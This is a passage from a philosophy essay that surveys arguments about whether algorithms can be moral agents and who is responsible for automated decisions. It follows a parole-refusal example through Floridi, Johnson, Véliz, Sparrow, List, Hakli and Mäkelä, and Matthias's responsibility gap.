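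This argument depends heavily on the camera. A camera might also show a nurse giving a fatal injection without showing whether she misread the label or meant to kill. Nobody would conclude that an accident and a murder are morally the same. Floridi would answer that the difference concerns her responsibility, and that she is the source of the death in both cases. But then the camera has shown only that H and W are both sources of good or harm, which Samuel could have accepted.

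In *Artificial agents and their moral nature*, Floridi considered four things that an artificial agent might lack.

Floridi replied that programs can already pursue goals, and that adding goals to the criteria would not help distinguish H from W. This seems right, since Samuel's checkers program played to win, even if the goal came from Samuel.

The objection from intentions is that a moral agent must mean to do what it does and be aware of doing it. Floridi replied that we cannot look directly into other minds, so it is better to judge agents by what we can observe. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, would still count people as moral agents even if they had no inner life. But courts cannot look into minds either, and they still infer intentions from threats, letters and preparations. Those inferences matter a great deal to their verdicts. Floridi can consistently say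 that intentions matter only to responsibility, but he then needs some other reason for calling something mindless a *moral* agent. He later described AI as agency without intelligence.

Floridi answered the objection that artificial agents lack freedom by arguing that their behaviour is not fully determined, and that they could have acted differently if they had chosen differently. But whether a system looks determined can depend on the level of abstraction. Floridi noted that a system usually looks undetermined because the chosen level leaves out whatever determines its next state. A spam filter may seem free to its user and completely determined to its engineer. If its freedom depended on the level, publishing its code could take that freedom away, which would be odd.

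Floridi thought the only objection with real strength was that a moral agent without responsibility is an empty idea. He granted that it would be ridiculous to blame a program, but replied that people make moral judgments all the time about those who are not responsible. Parents tell a small child that hitting is wrong long before she can be held responsible for it. A search-and-rescue dog can be the source of a morally good action, although for the dog the search is only a game.

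The example of the child shows that moral correction can come before responsibility. But parents correct her partly so that she will become responsible, and nobody expects a spam filter to do so. The example of the dog avoids that difficulty, but on the standard view a dog is not a moral agent. The rescue is certainly good and the dog certainly brought it about, but the dispute is over whether that makes the dog a moral agent.

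### The designer's level

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, used Floridi and Sanders's method to argue against them. They compared the user's level of abstraction with the designer's and asked whether a program that changes its own code could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does.

Grodzinsky and colleagues pictured an artificial agent as a program controlled by a table, which lists what it will do in each situation. If the program cannot modify its table, the designer can see that it differs from a human being, however lively it seems to the user. They concluded that such a program is not a moral agent and that its designer bears full responsibility for its behaviour. They then considered a program that can modify its whole table and can learn and form intentions in a technical sense. They argued that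 even if this program meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions, its designer retains strong moral responsibility.

A defender of Floridi and Sanders could reply that people might fail the same test. Suppose neuroscientists one day discover fixed rules by which experience changes the connections in a brain. Described at that level, a person would look like Menace with its boxes open, since her brain would change but the rules would not. Few people would conclude that she had stopped being a moral agent. If a detailed enough description can make human agency disappear too, the designer's view cannot by itself show that programs lack agency.

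This is a good reply on agency, but it does not help much with responsibility. Nobody designed the person, whereas someone designed the program, chose how it would learn and decided to release it. Floridi and Sanders can accept this, because on their definitions a program can be accountable for a harm while its designer is responsible for it. Their 2001 paper is harder to defend on this point, because it described programs as becoming too autonomous for their creators to be "morally accountable for their misbehaviour".

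The responsibility that Grodzinsky and colleagues assign to designers may also be derivative. An engineer who releases a program that can rewrite all its own rules knows that she cannot foresee what it will do, like Samuel with his checkers program. She may well be to blame for taking that risk, but it does not follow that she controlled or knew about the refusal of a particular claim three years later.

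### Who chooses the level

Johnson and Miller (2008), in *Un-making artificial moral agents*, objected to treating computer systems as separate from the people who design them and the social conditions in which people make and use them. Technology and Society's *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2017) makes a similar point. An internet bot can do nothing without the network, the operators who maintain it and the users who receive its results. Anyone who looks only at the software overlooks these people and may conclude that no human is responsible.

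The choice of level of abstraction can suit some people better than others. Floridi observed that users of commercial software usually cannot read its code, and that a level which hides the code is appropriate for them. At that level, a program that learns is an agent. An insurer could make its program an agent for claimants by keeping the code secret. If a court ordered the insurer to publish the code, the program would no longer be an agent for them. The insurer would have a reason to prefer the level at which the program made the decision.

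Floridi and Sanders have a strong reply, because they counted organisations as agents too. A company interacts with its staff and customers, changes its state from within and revises its strategies. At a level of abstraction that includes the company, the insurer is itself an accountable agent and cannot avoid accountability by blaming its software. Levels can be compared, so a claimant can also argue that a description that omits the insurer is the wrong one for deciding who should pay.

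The reply works only if people have a way to choose the right level when interests conflict. Floridi compares levels by standards that include how informative, coherent and elegant they are and how well they explain the data. None of these concerns fairness to the people affected. A description of the program alone might predict refusals very accurately and still be a poor basis for deciding what the insurer owes. People would have to choose the level based on the description's purpose, and in a dispute over a refused claim, one purpose is to find out who is accountable for the refusal.

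### Has "moral" changed its meaning?

A more basic complaint is that Floridi and Sanders gave the term "moral agent" a new meaning rather than discovering that some programs are moral agents. In one of Floridi's own examples, a program like Menace is the opponent in a commercial computer game. If it still loses after it has had enough time to learn, customers will find the game too easy and the product may fail. By the threshold definition, the program then behaves unethically, though most people would just call it a bad opponent.

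Floridi and Sanders also change the meaning of "autonomy." In moral philosophy, the word is closely connected with free will and responsibility, as Technology and Society points out. Floridi and Sanders use it to mean changing state without a stimulus, as a kitchen timer does when it rings. A reader who forgets this may greatly overestimate what they have shown about programs.

Floridi (2013), in *The Ethics of Information*, complained that people treat counterintuitive claims in ethics as silly, though in other subjects they accept that whales are not fish and that the earth spins at over 1,000 miles an hour. This is probably the best reply available, because ordinary usage can be wrong and a new classification can be an improvement.

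But reclassifying whales as mammals explained why they breathe air and suckle their young. Floridi's new classification is supposed to let people correct a harmful program without first finding someone to blame, which engineers could already do. They repair faulty brakes and raise riverbanks without calling the brakes or the river moral agents. The useful part of the theory is the distinction between being the source of a harm and being to blame for it, and we can keep that distinction while reserving "moral agent" for those who can be responsible.

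The second premise of the argument about fast machines, that the algorithm is not a moral agent, uses "moral agent" in the standard sense. Floridi and Sanders reject the premise only in their own sense of the term, and they agree that the program cannot be responsible. If no person controlled or knew about the refusal either, nobody is morally responsible for it under their theory. Anyone who wants to avoid that result by rejecting the second premise would have to show that a program can itself meet the conditions for responsibility.

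## 2006 to 2021: the arguments that algorithms are not moral agents

Between 2006 and 2021, several philosophers argued that an algorithm cannot be a moral agent in the standard sense, which includes being open to blame. They mostly agreed on this conclusion but disagreed about what the algorithm lacks. The disagreement matters because engineers might add a missing ability to a later machine, but an objection based on the machine having been built by someone would still apply.

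Suppose a state lets a program decide who gets parole. Engineers trained it on the records of former prisoners to estimate the chance that someone will commit another crime within three years. If the estimate is above 30%, the program refuses parole, and no official reviews the refusal. A prisoner called Paul scores 34%, partly because he had four addresses in the two years before his arrest. He kept moving because he was looking after his dying mother, but the program doesn't take the reason for his moves into account.

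### Intention

Deborah Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, compared computers with five conditions that philosophers typically set for an action:

- The agent has beliefs, desires and an intention to act.
- The agent does something outwardly.
- The inner state causes the outward behaviour.
- The behaviour has an effect.
- The effect falls on someone whom it can help or harm.

She thought computers plausibly meet all of these except the first. The parole program's calculation causes a refusal, and the refusal harms Paul by keeping him in prison. Her argument concerns what lies behind the calculation:

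1. A moral agent acts from mental states, including an intention to act that comes from the agent's own freedom.
2. Computers have no mental states, and even if we stretched the word "mental" to cover their internal states, they would have no such intention.
3. So computers are not moral agents.

Johnson treated intention as something beyond belief and desire. In her example, John and Jack have the same beliefs and desires about Mary, and each has a gun at hand, but only John shoots her. On this view, the difference is that John freely formed an intention and Jack did not.

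Defenders of machine agency can object that some learning systems behave in ways their programmers can neither predict nor understand, which looks a little like freedom. Johnson replied that we have no way of knowing whether a computer's unpredictability resembles human freedom in the morally relevant way. This is a fair answer to anyone who infers freedom from unpredictability, since a roulette wheel is unpredictable but not free. But it supports only the claim that we don't know, which is weaker than her conclusion that computers "can never be" moral agents. Philosophers who think that freedom is compatible with physical causes will also reject her account of John and Jack, and would look for some difference in how the two men weighed their reasons.

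Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, proposed weaker conditions, arguing that a robot could be a moral agent without being a person. Among other things, it would have to be significantly independent of its programmers and operators, and people would have to be unable to explain its behaviour without ascribing to it a disposition or intention to do good or harm. The parole program fails even this test, because anyone who knows its scoring method and 30% limit can explain Paul's refusal without mentioning ill will.

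Johnson still considered computers moral entities, not morally neutral objects. Designers deliberately make an artifact ready to respond to certain inputs in certain ways, whereas a stone has its properties by nature. She called this readiness the artifact's intentionality. In one of her examples, a child steps on a landmine years after a battle and dies. Neither the designer nor the soldiers meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded.

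She applied the same analysis to a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them and learns better methods as it goes. After a while, its designer and user may not know exactly how it works. In her view, this only means they took a risk when they made and released it. Brey takes a similar middle position, calling artifacts "moral factors" in the networks they belong to. In Paul's case, this means looking at the company that built the program, the program itself and the officials who used it, because all three contributed to the refusal.

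### Consciousness and feeling

Himma (2009), in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, started with agency in general. Dogs and people can both perform acts, while a tree cannot, since growing leaves is not something it does by acting. People differ from dogs in being able to deliberate about reasons. A manufactured thing could be an agent too if it met the same criteria, but a moral agent must also be accountable for its behaviour. Semler (2025) lists Himma among those who hold that deliberation and understanding require consciousness, which suggests the following argument:

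1. A moral agent must be able to understand reasons and deliberate about them.
2. Understanding and deliberation require consciousness.
3. The program is not conscious.
4. So the program is not a moral agent.

The second premise is the most open to doubt. A functionalist, who defines mental abilities by what they do and not by how they feel, would say that a machine deliberates if it compares considerations, answers objections and changes its decision accordingly. People also settle many questions without consciously thinking them through. Himma's defenders can reply that things still matter to a person who decides by habit, but then they have to explain what experience contributes.

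Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, offered an explanation based on sentience, by which she meant the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. Philosophers of mind use "zombie" for an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves in the same way but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity, betray its friends and apologise, without ever feeling sympathy or guilt. Véliz thought that such a creature could do good and harm, as a hurricane can do harm, but that it could not be a moral agent. She regarded algorithms as something like moral zombies, though only in some of the tasks they perform. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

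1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. Only beings that value things can act for moral reasons, and only beings that feel can value things.
3. The program feels nothing.
4. So the program is not a moral agent.

If someone asks a moral zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, the zombie moves. But it has never felt pain, so Véliz doubted that it was responding to the reason it was given. Engineers could likewise give the parole program a number for the harm of a year in prison. The program could weigh that number against others, but the number would only be an item in a calculation. Véliz did not require an agent to have had the same experience as the person affected. Someone who has never given birth can still want to relieve labour pains, because they know what pain is.

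Véliz also examined eight things that philosophers have meant by "autonomy" and found only two relevant to moral agency: governing oneself and responding to reasons. Acting without human help is not enough, since a tornado does that. She gave the example of American for-profit colleges, which sold expensive and nearly worthless degrees. Algorithms found likely customers among people in poor postcodes who had clicked on advertisements for payday loans, but no algorithm could consider whether this was right or refuse to continue. Likewise, the parole program could not respond to any reasons Paul might give it in a letter about his mother.

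But suppose engineers build a better program that reads Paul's letter, disregards the addresses and releases him. If it does everything a conscientious official would do, a functionalist will ask what it still lacks. Véliz gave two answers. She doubted that engineers would ever build such a program, because programs follow instructions that only stand in for moral reasons. For example, a program told not to make people cry, as a substitute for not making them suffer, would not vaccinate children. She also warned that if people treat algorithms as moral agents, those who make and use them will escape blame.

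Neither answer shows that feeling is necessary. Véliz's doubt about engineers is a prediction, and the danger to accountability is a reason not to call a program a moral agent even if it is one. Her argument therefore depends on the second premise, which she took from David Hume, who held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act morally. Immanuel Kant, by contrast, admired the man who feels no sympathy but helps others out of duty. Kant's man still knew what suffering was like, so his case counts more against requiring sympathy than against requiring sentience.

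Punishment raises the same disagreement. Véliz argued that locking a robot in a cell would be mere theatre, because losing freedom is a punishment only for those who value it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* replies in effect that a military robot will sometimes make mistakes and would be more useful if it could interpret human blame and respond properly. Such a robot might improve a good deal, but it need not have suffered anything to adjust its behaviour after a reprimand, and Floridi and Sanders had already allowed that people can correct an agent without punishing it.

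### Judgment and the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, made two objections to autonomous weapons that also apply to parole. One is about judgment:

1. Nobody can reduce good moral judgment to a set of rules.
2. A program can only follow rules.
3. So a program cannot exercise good moral judgment.

After Paul's case, the state could change the program to ignore changes of address by people who were caring for a relative. But the next prisoner may have moved to escape a violent partner, and the one after that may have lied about caring for a relative. Each exception would need further exceptions, and someone would still have to notice when a new one was needed.

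The second premise is the obvious one to criticise, because programmers no longer write down everything that a program does. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, described two ways of trying to build ethics into a machine. Engineers can write moral constraints into it, or they can train it on thousands of situations paired with the right response. A trained machine might pick up patterns that nobody could state as rules, much as people learn from examples. List thought that training could bring a machine closer to human judgment but would make its reliability harder to check beforehand. A defender of the argument can answer that the machine has learned to imitate past judgments, not to judge. If earlier parole boards were wrong about people who moved often, a machine trained on their decisions will probably be wrong too. But a new board member also learns from flawed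 colleagues, so this sharply distinguishes her from the machine only if she can recognise their mistakes and it cannot.

The other objection would apply even to a program that never made a mistake:

1. A decision is fully good, morally speaking, only if someone makes it for the right reasons.
2. A program has no reasons of its own.
3. So a program's decisions are morally deficient even when they are correct.

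Suppose a board member releases Paul because his brother has bribed her. Paul should be free, but she deserves no credit for freeing him. The program would deserve no credit either, because it has no motive.

Prisoners might reasonably care more about accuracy. If a human board wrongly refuses eight people in a hundred and the program wrongly refuses three, the five additional people the board refuses have little reason to prefer it for its motives. Purves and colleagues could accept this, because a decision that is flawed in one respect may still be better overall. They hoped their objections would not also count against autonomous technology outside war. It is hard to see why the need for right reasons would apply to killing and not to imprisonment, but it doesn't settle whether to use the machine in either case. It is a stronger argument against moral agency, since praise and blame usually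 depend on a person's reasons.

### A decision of one's own

Most of these philosophers looked for an internal feature that machines lack. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) argued that philosophers should pay more attention to ethics itself. He drew on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, who held that a moral problem always belongs to a particular person.

Sparrow imagined three men who take advice. Brian uses an app to work out the cost of a mortgage, and Charles lets a reliable garage decide how to repair his car. Adam's father is in a coma. With treatment he would probably survive, but if he dies his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it recommends and sleeps soundly. Brian and Charles have behaved sensibly, but Adam seems shallow. Brian can leave his arithmetic to someone else, but Adam can't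 hand over his decision in the same way, and he is the one who will feel remorse if he later thinks it was wrong.

Moral advice also differs from technical advice because its weight depends on who gives it. A sentence can be profound when it comes from someone who has lived through a similar choice, and banal when someone prints it on a tea towel. Machines have not lived, so they lack this kind of authority. Sparrow's argument against machine agency goes further:

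1. A moral agent's decisions are its own in the sense that it could feel remorse for them.
2. We can attribute remorse only where we can distinguish the real thing from a pretence, which takes expressive faces and bodies and a life shared with others.
3. Machines have none of these.
4. So machines are not moral agents.

The program could add "we regret this decision" to its letter to Paul, but nobody could sensibly wonder whether guilt was ruining its life.

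One weakness is that parole differs from Adam's choice about his father. Paul's chances should not depend on who reviews his file, and a good board tries to reach the decision any fair board would reach. Sparrow can still say that each member has to live with what she did. That is true, but it connects ethics to a particular person through responsibility, not through reasoning, which the board wants to keep as impersonal as possible.

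The second premise is also disputable. We can recognise remorse in a letter from someone whose face we have never seen. Sparrow could reply that we already know the writer is a human being, but that would make the face less important than the life behind it. A critic may add that our inability to detect remorse in a machine does not prove that there is none. Sparrow rejected that reasoning. Following Ludwig Wittgenstein, he held that we normally see other people's feelings in their faces rather than infer them. He thought that if no output from a machine could settle whether its feelings were real, we would have no basis for speaking of its feelings. Someone who thinks feelings are private facts that others may fail to discover will not accept this.

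If Sparrow is right, people do all the ethics involved in using AI. He concluded that the designers, the users or both become responsible for whatever a machine does, including in situations they could not anticipate. That would rule out a responsibility gap, but it would also mean blaming people for things they did not foresee.

### Where the values came from

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä noticed a pattern in this debate. A critic names an ability that robots lack, and engineers promise to include it in the next model. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), they therefore granted the engineers everything. They supposed that robots might become conscious, have emotions, reflect on their values and keep the ones with the best reasons behind them. They argued that even this might not be enough, and they developed the argument in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019):

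1. Responsibility requires autonomy, and autonomy depends partly on how an agent acquired its values and abilities.
2. An agent is not autonomous if others engineered its values and abilities.
3. Engineers gave the robot its values and abilities.
4. So the robot is not responsible, whatever it can do.

The first premise comes from the philosopher Alfred Mele. In his best-known example, Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day because of values she developed herself. Her colleague Beth is more relaxed until brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values. The two women now have the same values, but Mele denied that Beth is autonomous when she acts on hers.

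A new robot, however, is more like a small child than like Beth. The brainwashers overrode values that Beth already had, whereas a new robot has none to override, and a child's parents also shape her first values without asking her. Hakli and Mäkelä themselves described a soldier's son whose upbringing did not prevent him from becoming responsible. He absorbs his tyrannical father's outlook and becomes a mercenary, but after a few years of killing he begins to doubt what he is doing, gives up nearly all his old values and becomes a peace activist.

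Hakli and Mäkelä doubted that anyone could tell the same story about a robot. But if their reason is that the son can revise his values and the robot cannot, then the robot lacks an ability, and they had agreed to grant it every ability. A better reply is that parents have only loose control over a child, who also meets teachers, friends and books, while a manufacturer can decide quite precisely what a robot will care about. This reply works well for the parole program, since the state chose the 30% limit, but less well for a machine that develops its values through long experience. List pointed out that some systems might evolve in an artificial environment without anyone designing them.

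In a talk summarised by FCAI, a Finnish AI research centre, Hakli separated the question of whether AI machines can be responsible from the question of whether AI research can be. He thought only the research could.

### What companies show

List took the other side, mainly by comparing machines with companies. He counted something as an agent if it has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. Economists and political scientists routinely ascribe beliefs and goals to firms and governments to explain what they do. List argued that if we cannot explain an organisation's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have good provisional grounds for believing it is one.

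An organisation can even reach a conclusion that none of its members accepts. Suppose three people on a parole board agree to release a prisoner if he is low-risk, has a home to go to and has finished his training. They vote on each condition separately.

| | Low risk | Has a home | Finished training | Should he go free? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second member | Yes | No | Yes | No |
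| Third member | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Board, by majority on each condition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three members think he should stay in prison, but the board releases him. If he then attacks someone, it is not obvious that any member is to blame for a decision they all thought was wrong.

List's argument for machines builds on cases like this:

1. Something is fit to bear responsibility if it can make moral judgments and act on them, and also meets the knowledge and control conditions.
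2. Some companies meet these conditions, although no company is conscious.
3. Nothing about electronic hardware prevents a machine from meeting them too.
4. So a machine could, in principle, be a responsible moral agent.

He was careful not to argue that machines must be responsible just because that would be convenient. If a hurricane destroys a town and no person is to blame, it doesn't follow that the hurricane is to blame. But he thought companies could have the capacities needed for responsibility. They have ethics committees and compliance departments, and outsiders can give them moral reasons and demand reasons in return. His main example was the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found carelessness throughout the company, but the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match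 the harm. Blaming the company itself might have made up for that shortfall.

List thought that only beings with at least the potential for conscious experience can be moral patients, meaning beings that matter morally for their own sake. He did not think moral agency required consciousness, so in his view a company or a machine could be a moral agent without being a moral patient.

Hakli and Mäkelä rejected the argument that companies are moral agents. They argued that members set up an organisation for their own purposes, choose its procedures and carry out all its actions. Even if the board's voting method produces a result that no member wants, the members still chose that method. This is convincing for three people who could change the method tomorrow, but less so for an old company whose founders are dead and whose staff have inherited rules that none of them could change alone. Hakli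 and Mäkelä also acknowledged that their point does not fully apply to robots, because a robot can act by itself, while a group can act only through its members.

A more serious difficulty for List is that companies are made up of conscious people. When a company listens to a complaint, somebody in it listens. The comparison therefore shows that a moral agent need not have a single mind of its own, but not that it can do without minds altogether. List recognised that a machine has no members to supply these abilities. He answered that different mechanisms can produce the same ability, so a machine might respond to moral reasons in some other way. That may be true, but Himma and Véliz deny it, and the comparison with companies cannot settle the disagreement.

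List did not think the systems of 2021 qualified. The parole program has reliable information about addresses but cannot judge whether its refusal is fair. He proposed that regulators allow autonomous systems to make high-stakes decisions only if the systems are fit to bear responsibility or legal representatives take full responsibility for them. Under that rule, the state could use its program only if someone agreed to take responsibility for Paul's refusal.

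### Whether people decide who counts

All the arguments so far assume that facts about what a machine is like settle its moral standing. Torrance (2014), in *Artificial consciousness and artificial ethics*, calls this realism and contrasts it with the view of Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, who hold that moral status depends on social conditions and cannot be described independently of those who ascribe it. The dispute is mostly about moral patients, but the same reasoning could apply to agents. People blame a colleague without first testing her for consciousness, because they already treat her as someone who can be at fault.

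This seems to make it too hard for a society to be wrong about moral standing. Whole societies have denied moral standing to slaves, and they were wrong. Coeckelbergh's defenders can reply that the abolitionists belonged to those societies and changed how people treated each other from within. But the abolitionists argued largely from what enslaved people could suffer, think and do. Those facts were true whether or not slaveholders recognised them, which favours the realist.

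Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe suggested in 2020 that philosophers should stop asking what moral agency requires and ask instead which human practices should include machines, and to what extent. Véliz found this unsatisfying. She argued that if a machine is not a moral agent, someone else must take responsibility for what it does, and if it is one, we should presumably sue it, imprison it and grant it rights.

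In her objection, she treats these practices as a package, but they often occur separately. People can sue a company but cannot imprison it. Officials could require the parole program to record its reasons, and could correct its errors, without anyone resenting it. In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Gogoshin (2021) also started from how people actually hold each other responsible. She argued that robots that follow moral rules could belong to the moral community because of their behaviour. Behdadi and Munthe's question still does not replace the older one, because to decide whether the practice of blame should include the program, we need to know what blame is for and whether the program can play its part.

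### Psychopaths and people raised under manipulation

Psychopaths are a useful test of whether moral agency requires feeling, because they can be highly intelligent and can report what other people consider wrong, but feel little guilt or sympathy. Véliz agreed with the philosopher Neil Levy that they are not full moral agents. She argued that feeling is necessary for moral agency but not sufficient, and mentioned evidence that psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous.

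Courts still convict psychopaths. If they are right to blame psychopaths as well as lock them up, a person can be responsible without caring about the victim. Not caring would then not excuse a machine either, and Véliz would have to rely on some other effect of feeling. If Levy is right, fluent moral talk is poor evidence of moral agency in a person or a machine. The case of psychopaths does not settle which view is correct, but it is difficult to blame them fully while excusing machines only because they do not care.

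Suppose a sect raises a man in isolation and teaches him that prisoners deserve no mercy. He joins the parole board and refuses Paul parole. He is conscious, can suffer and acts intentionally, so the arguments from intention, consciousness and sentience give no reason to excuse him. List would excuse him at least partly, because List treats brainwashed people as lacking information they need to judge their choices. In Hakli and Mäkelä's argument, the relevant fact is that his values came from the sect.

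We could tell the two explanations apart by giving him a year among other people, with books and time to think. If he then considered the case for mercy and still refused every prisoner, most of us would begin to blame him, even though his values came from the sect. His history seems to matter mainly because of what it has left him unable to see or reconsider. This is a reason to ask what a machine can do now, more than who made it. It does not help the case for treating the parole program as a moral agent, because a year of letters from prisoners would not lead the program to reconsider anything.

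### Which arguments apply to every machine

Most of the arguments rely on features of machines that engineers could change, so they don't show that every possible machine would fail to be a moral agent.

| Argument | What a machine would need to escape it | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Mental states and a free intention to act | Every machine, according to Johnson, though her reasons support only doubt |
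| Consciousness | Experience | Machines that are not conscious |
| Sentience | Pleasure and pain, and perhaps a body | Machines that cannot feel |
| Judgment | A way of judging that goes beyond rules | Machines that only follow rules |
| Right reasons | Reasons of its own | Machines without motives |
| Remorse | A life among people and an expressive body | Nearly every machine |
| History | Values that it came to hold for itself | Every machine whose values others engineered |

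Véliz allowed that robots might one day have desires and values, but she thought these would come from sentience, not computing power. Sparrow limited his conclusion to "the foreseeable future" but struggled to imagine an exception. He suspected that if something lived among us and felt remorse, it would be unclear whether it was still a machine. His conclusion therefore depends partly on what we are willing to call a machine, which makes it harder to refute but less informative.

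The argument from history comes closest to excluding everything people build, because no later improvement can change a machine's origin. But the cases of the soldier's son and the man from the sect count against it more than against the other arguments. None of the arguments therefore shows convincingly that a machine could never be a moral agent.

The parole program is a much easier case. It has no intentions or feelings, it cannot reconsider its standards, and the state set its limit. Even List, who was the most willing to count machines as responsible, would not count this one. So whichever argument is correct, the premise that the algorithm is not a moral agent holds for programs like this. Paul will have to look for someone to blame among people and organisations.

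## 2004 to 2024: who is responsible when no one controlled the decision

Everyone Paul asks about why he was refused may have an excuse. The officials never saw his file, and the engineers, who had never heard of him, trained the program on the records the state gave them. In 2004 Andreas Matthias, then at the University of Kassel's computing centre, introduced the term "responsibility gap" for situations like this. Philosophers have since disagreed about whether such gaps exist, and about who should pay, explain or apologise if they do.

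### Matthias on learning machines

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, started with ordinary products. A manufacturer tells buyers what a device will do, usually in a manual, and that information gives them control over it. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

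In one of Matthias's examples, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Radio signals take 20 minutes to travel each way, so she cannot prevent a fall that happens within 40 minutes of the first sign of danger. Matthias thought that nobody is to blame for such a loss and that society as a whole bears the cost.

Matthias argued that learning machines would make such cases common, even without the distance. One kind, the neural network, passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, and the trainers change the weights until the network gives roughly the right output for each example. Matthias described a network that looks for lung cancer cells in microscope images. Its makers can test it on more images, but it contains no list of rules for them to read and correct, so they cannot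 inspect it to see what it has learned or failed to learn.

Another kind uses reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and adjusts itself according to the results, often while people are already using it. Matthias's example was a program that controls 16 lifts in a 90-floor tower. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, the program should learn to keep idle lifts there, and to stop when the conference ends. It learns by trial and error, so its makers have to allow some errors. Suppose it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The makers may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but they could not have predicted her wait. By then, the building's occupants had changed the program's behaviour as much as its makers had.

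Matthias also mentioned speed, and thought nobody could control the lifts, or the computer that runs a nuclear power plant, in real time. The cancer program makes more diagnoses than experts can check, since it is meant for places that have no experienced pathologist. Matthias observed that nobody would need the program if an expert could check every diagnosis.

Not all of Matthias's examples support his argument. The makers of the cancer program deliberately designed it to produce false alarms rather than miss cancers. They did not know which healthy patients would get frightening news, but they knew that some would. Their best excuse is that they made the right trade-off, not that they were ignorant. Matthias dismissed statistical knowledge because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not rule out an error. But a manufacturer who knows about the other 3% may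 still have to justify selling the lifts. Matthias admitted in a note that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling them without a proper warning. So his responsibility gap covers the particular error, but the manufacturer may still be to blame for the decision to sell.

### Sparrow's argument by elimination

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an aircraft, controlled by artificial intelligence, that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. It does not malfunction or misidentify them. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or that killing them would frighten others. If a human pilot did this, it would be a war crime. Sparrow argued as follows:

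1. It is wrong to use a weapon in war if, typically, nobody can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The candidates for responsibility are the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine.
3. If the weapon is autonomous enough, none of them can justly be held responsible.
4. So it is wrong to use such a weapon.

Sparrow defended the first premise as a minimal form of respect for the enemy. Relatives of the dead, he argued, are entitled to know who was responsible and why that person did it. Accidents happen in every war, but he objected to weapons that regularly leave nobody responsible.

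He excused the programmers if they had warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets. A weapon that learns may also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compared blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.

The officer is a more plausible candidate. Someone who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that shells will go astray, and Sparrow thought the same could be true of someone who used the weapons of 2007. But if a later weapon really chose its own targets, he thought it would be unfair to punish the officer for its choices. He ruled out the machine mainly because punishment requires suffering, and nobody could make it suffer in a way that mattered morally.

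Sparrow did not think that human approval would solve the problem for long. Air combat was becoming so fast that pilots might soon not have enough time to make decisions. An army that waited for human approval would then lose to one that didn't. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may rely on a computer to identify other aircraft as friend or foe.

*Killer Robots* argues that a machine could be independent enough to excuse the officer without being responsible itself. It compares such a machine to child soldiers, who make real choices without fully understanding them. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that Sparrow's case rests on an incoherent assumption, but child soldiers show that someone can make a decision without being fully responsible for it.

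The same example also creates a difficulty for Sparrow's argument. If child soldiers chose to massacre a village, most people would still blame their commander, because he gave guns to children he knew could not judge properly. Johannes Himmelreich made a related objection in 2019, arguing that commanders do control whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. An officer who can leave the weapon in its hangar controls whether it kills anybody, even if he doesn't control whom it kills.

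Whether that makes her blameworthy depends on what she knew. If tests suggested one unlawful attack per 100 missions and she ordered 200, she should have expected about two. She would be to blame for taking that risk unless something very important justified it. If every test suggested that the weapon was safe, she may have a good excuse, but so may an officer whose ordinary missile has a hidden defect. Sparrow's list of candidates also omits the army, the government and the manufacturer. Anyone who agrees with List that organisations can be responsible will want to consider them before concluding that nobody is responsible.

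### Floridi's faultless responsibility

Matthias and Sparrow looked for a person who met the usual conditions for responsibility. In *Faultless responsibility*, Floridi (2016) proposed dropping some of those conditions. He focused on distributed moral actions, in which many agents together bring about a good or evil outcome although each agent's own action is morally neutral.

Suppose a street beside a hospital can carry 1,000 cars an hour. Four navigation companies have programs that send drivers down it when the main road is busy. One afternoon each program sends 300 cars an hour. Any three would send 900, which the street could carry. All four send 1,200, so the street jams, an ambulance gets stuck and a patient dies. Nobody intended this, and the programs redirected the drivers before anyone at the companies noticed.

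Floridi thought that traditional ethics overlooks such cases because it concentrates on intentions. A may have helped to cause a jam by trying to save its drivers time, without intending the jam. The four companies together may not have intended it either. If people are responsible only for what they intend, nobody is responsible for the patient's death.

Floridi therefore started from the condition of whoever or whatever the action affects. He compared the possible starting points for ethics to the cook, the cooking and what has been cooked. As an example, he described a system with four possible states, one evil, two neutral and one good. If an action moves the system from a neutral state to the evil one, we can tell that it is worse off without knowing who performed the action or why.

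His procedure for assigning responsibility imitates the training of a neural network. Signals pass forward through the network to produce an output, and the trainers then work backwards from the error to adjust the weights. Floridi treated a group of people, programs and organisations in a similar way:

1. Identify the harmful outcome.
2. Identify the network of agents that caused it.
3. Hold each of them equally and fully responsible by default.
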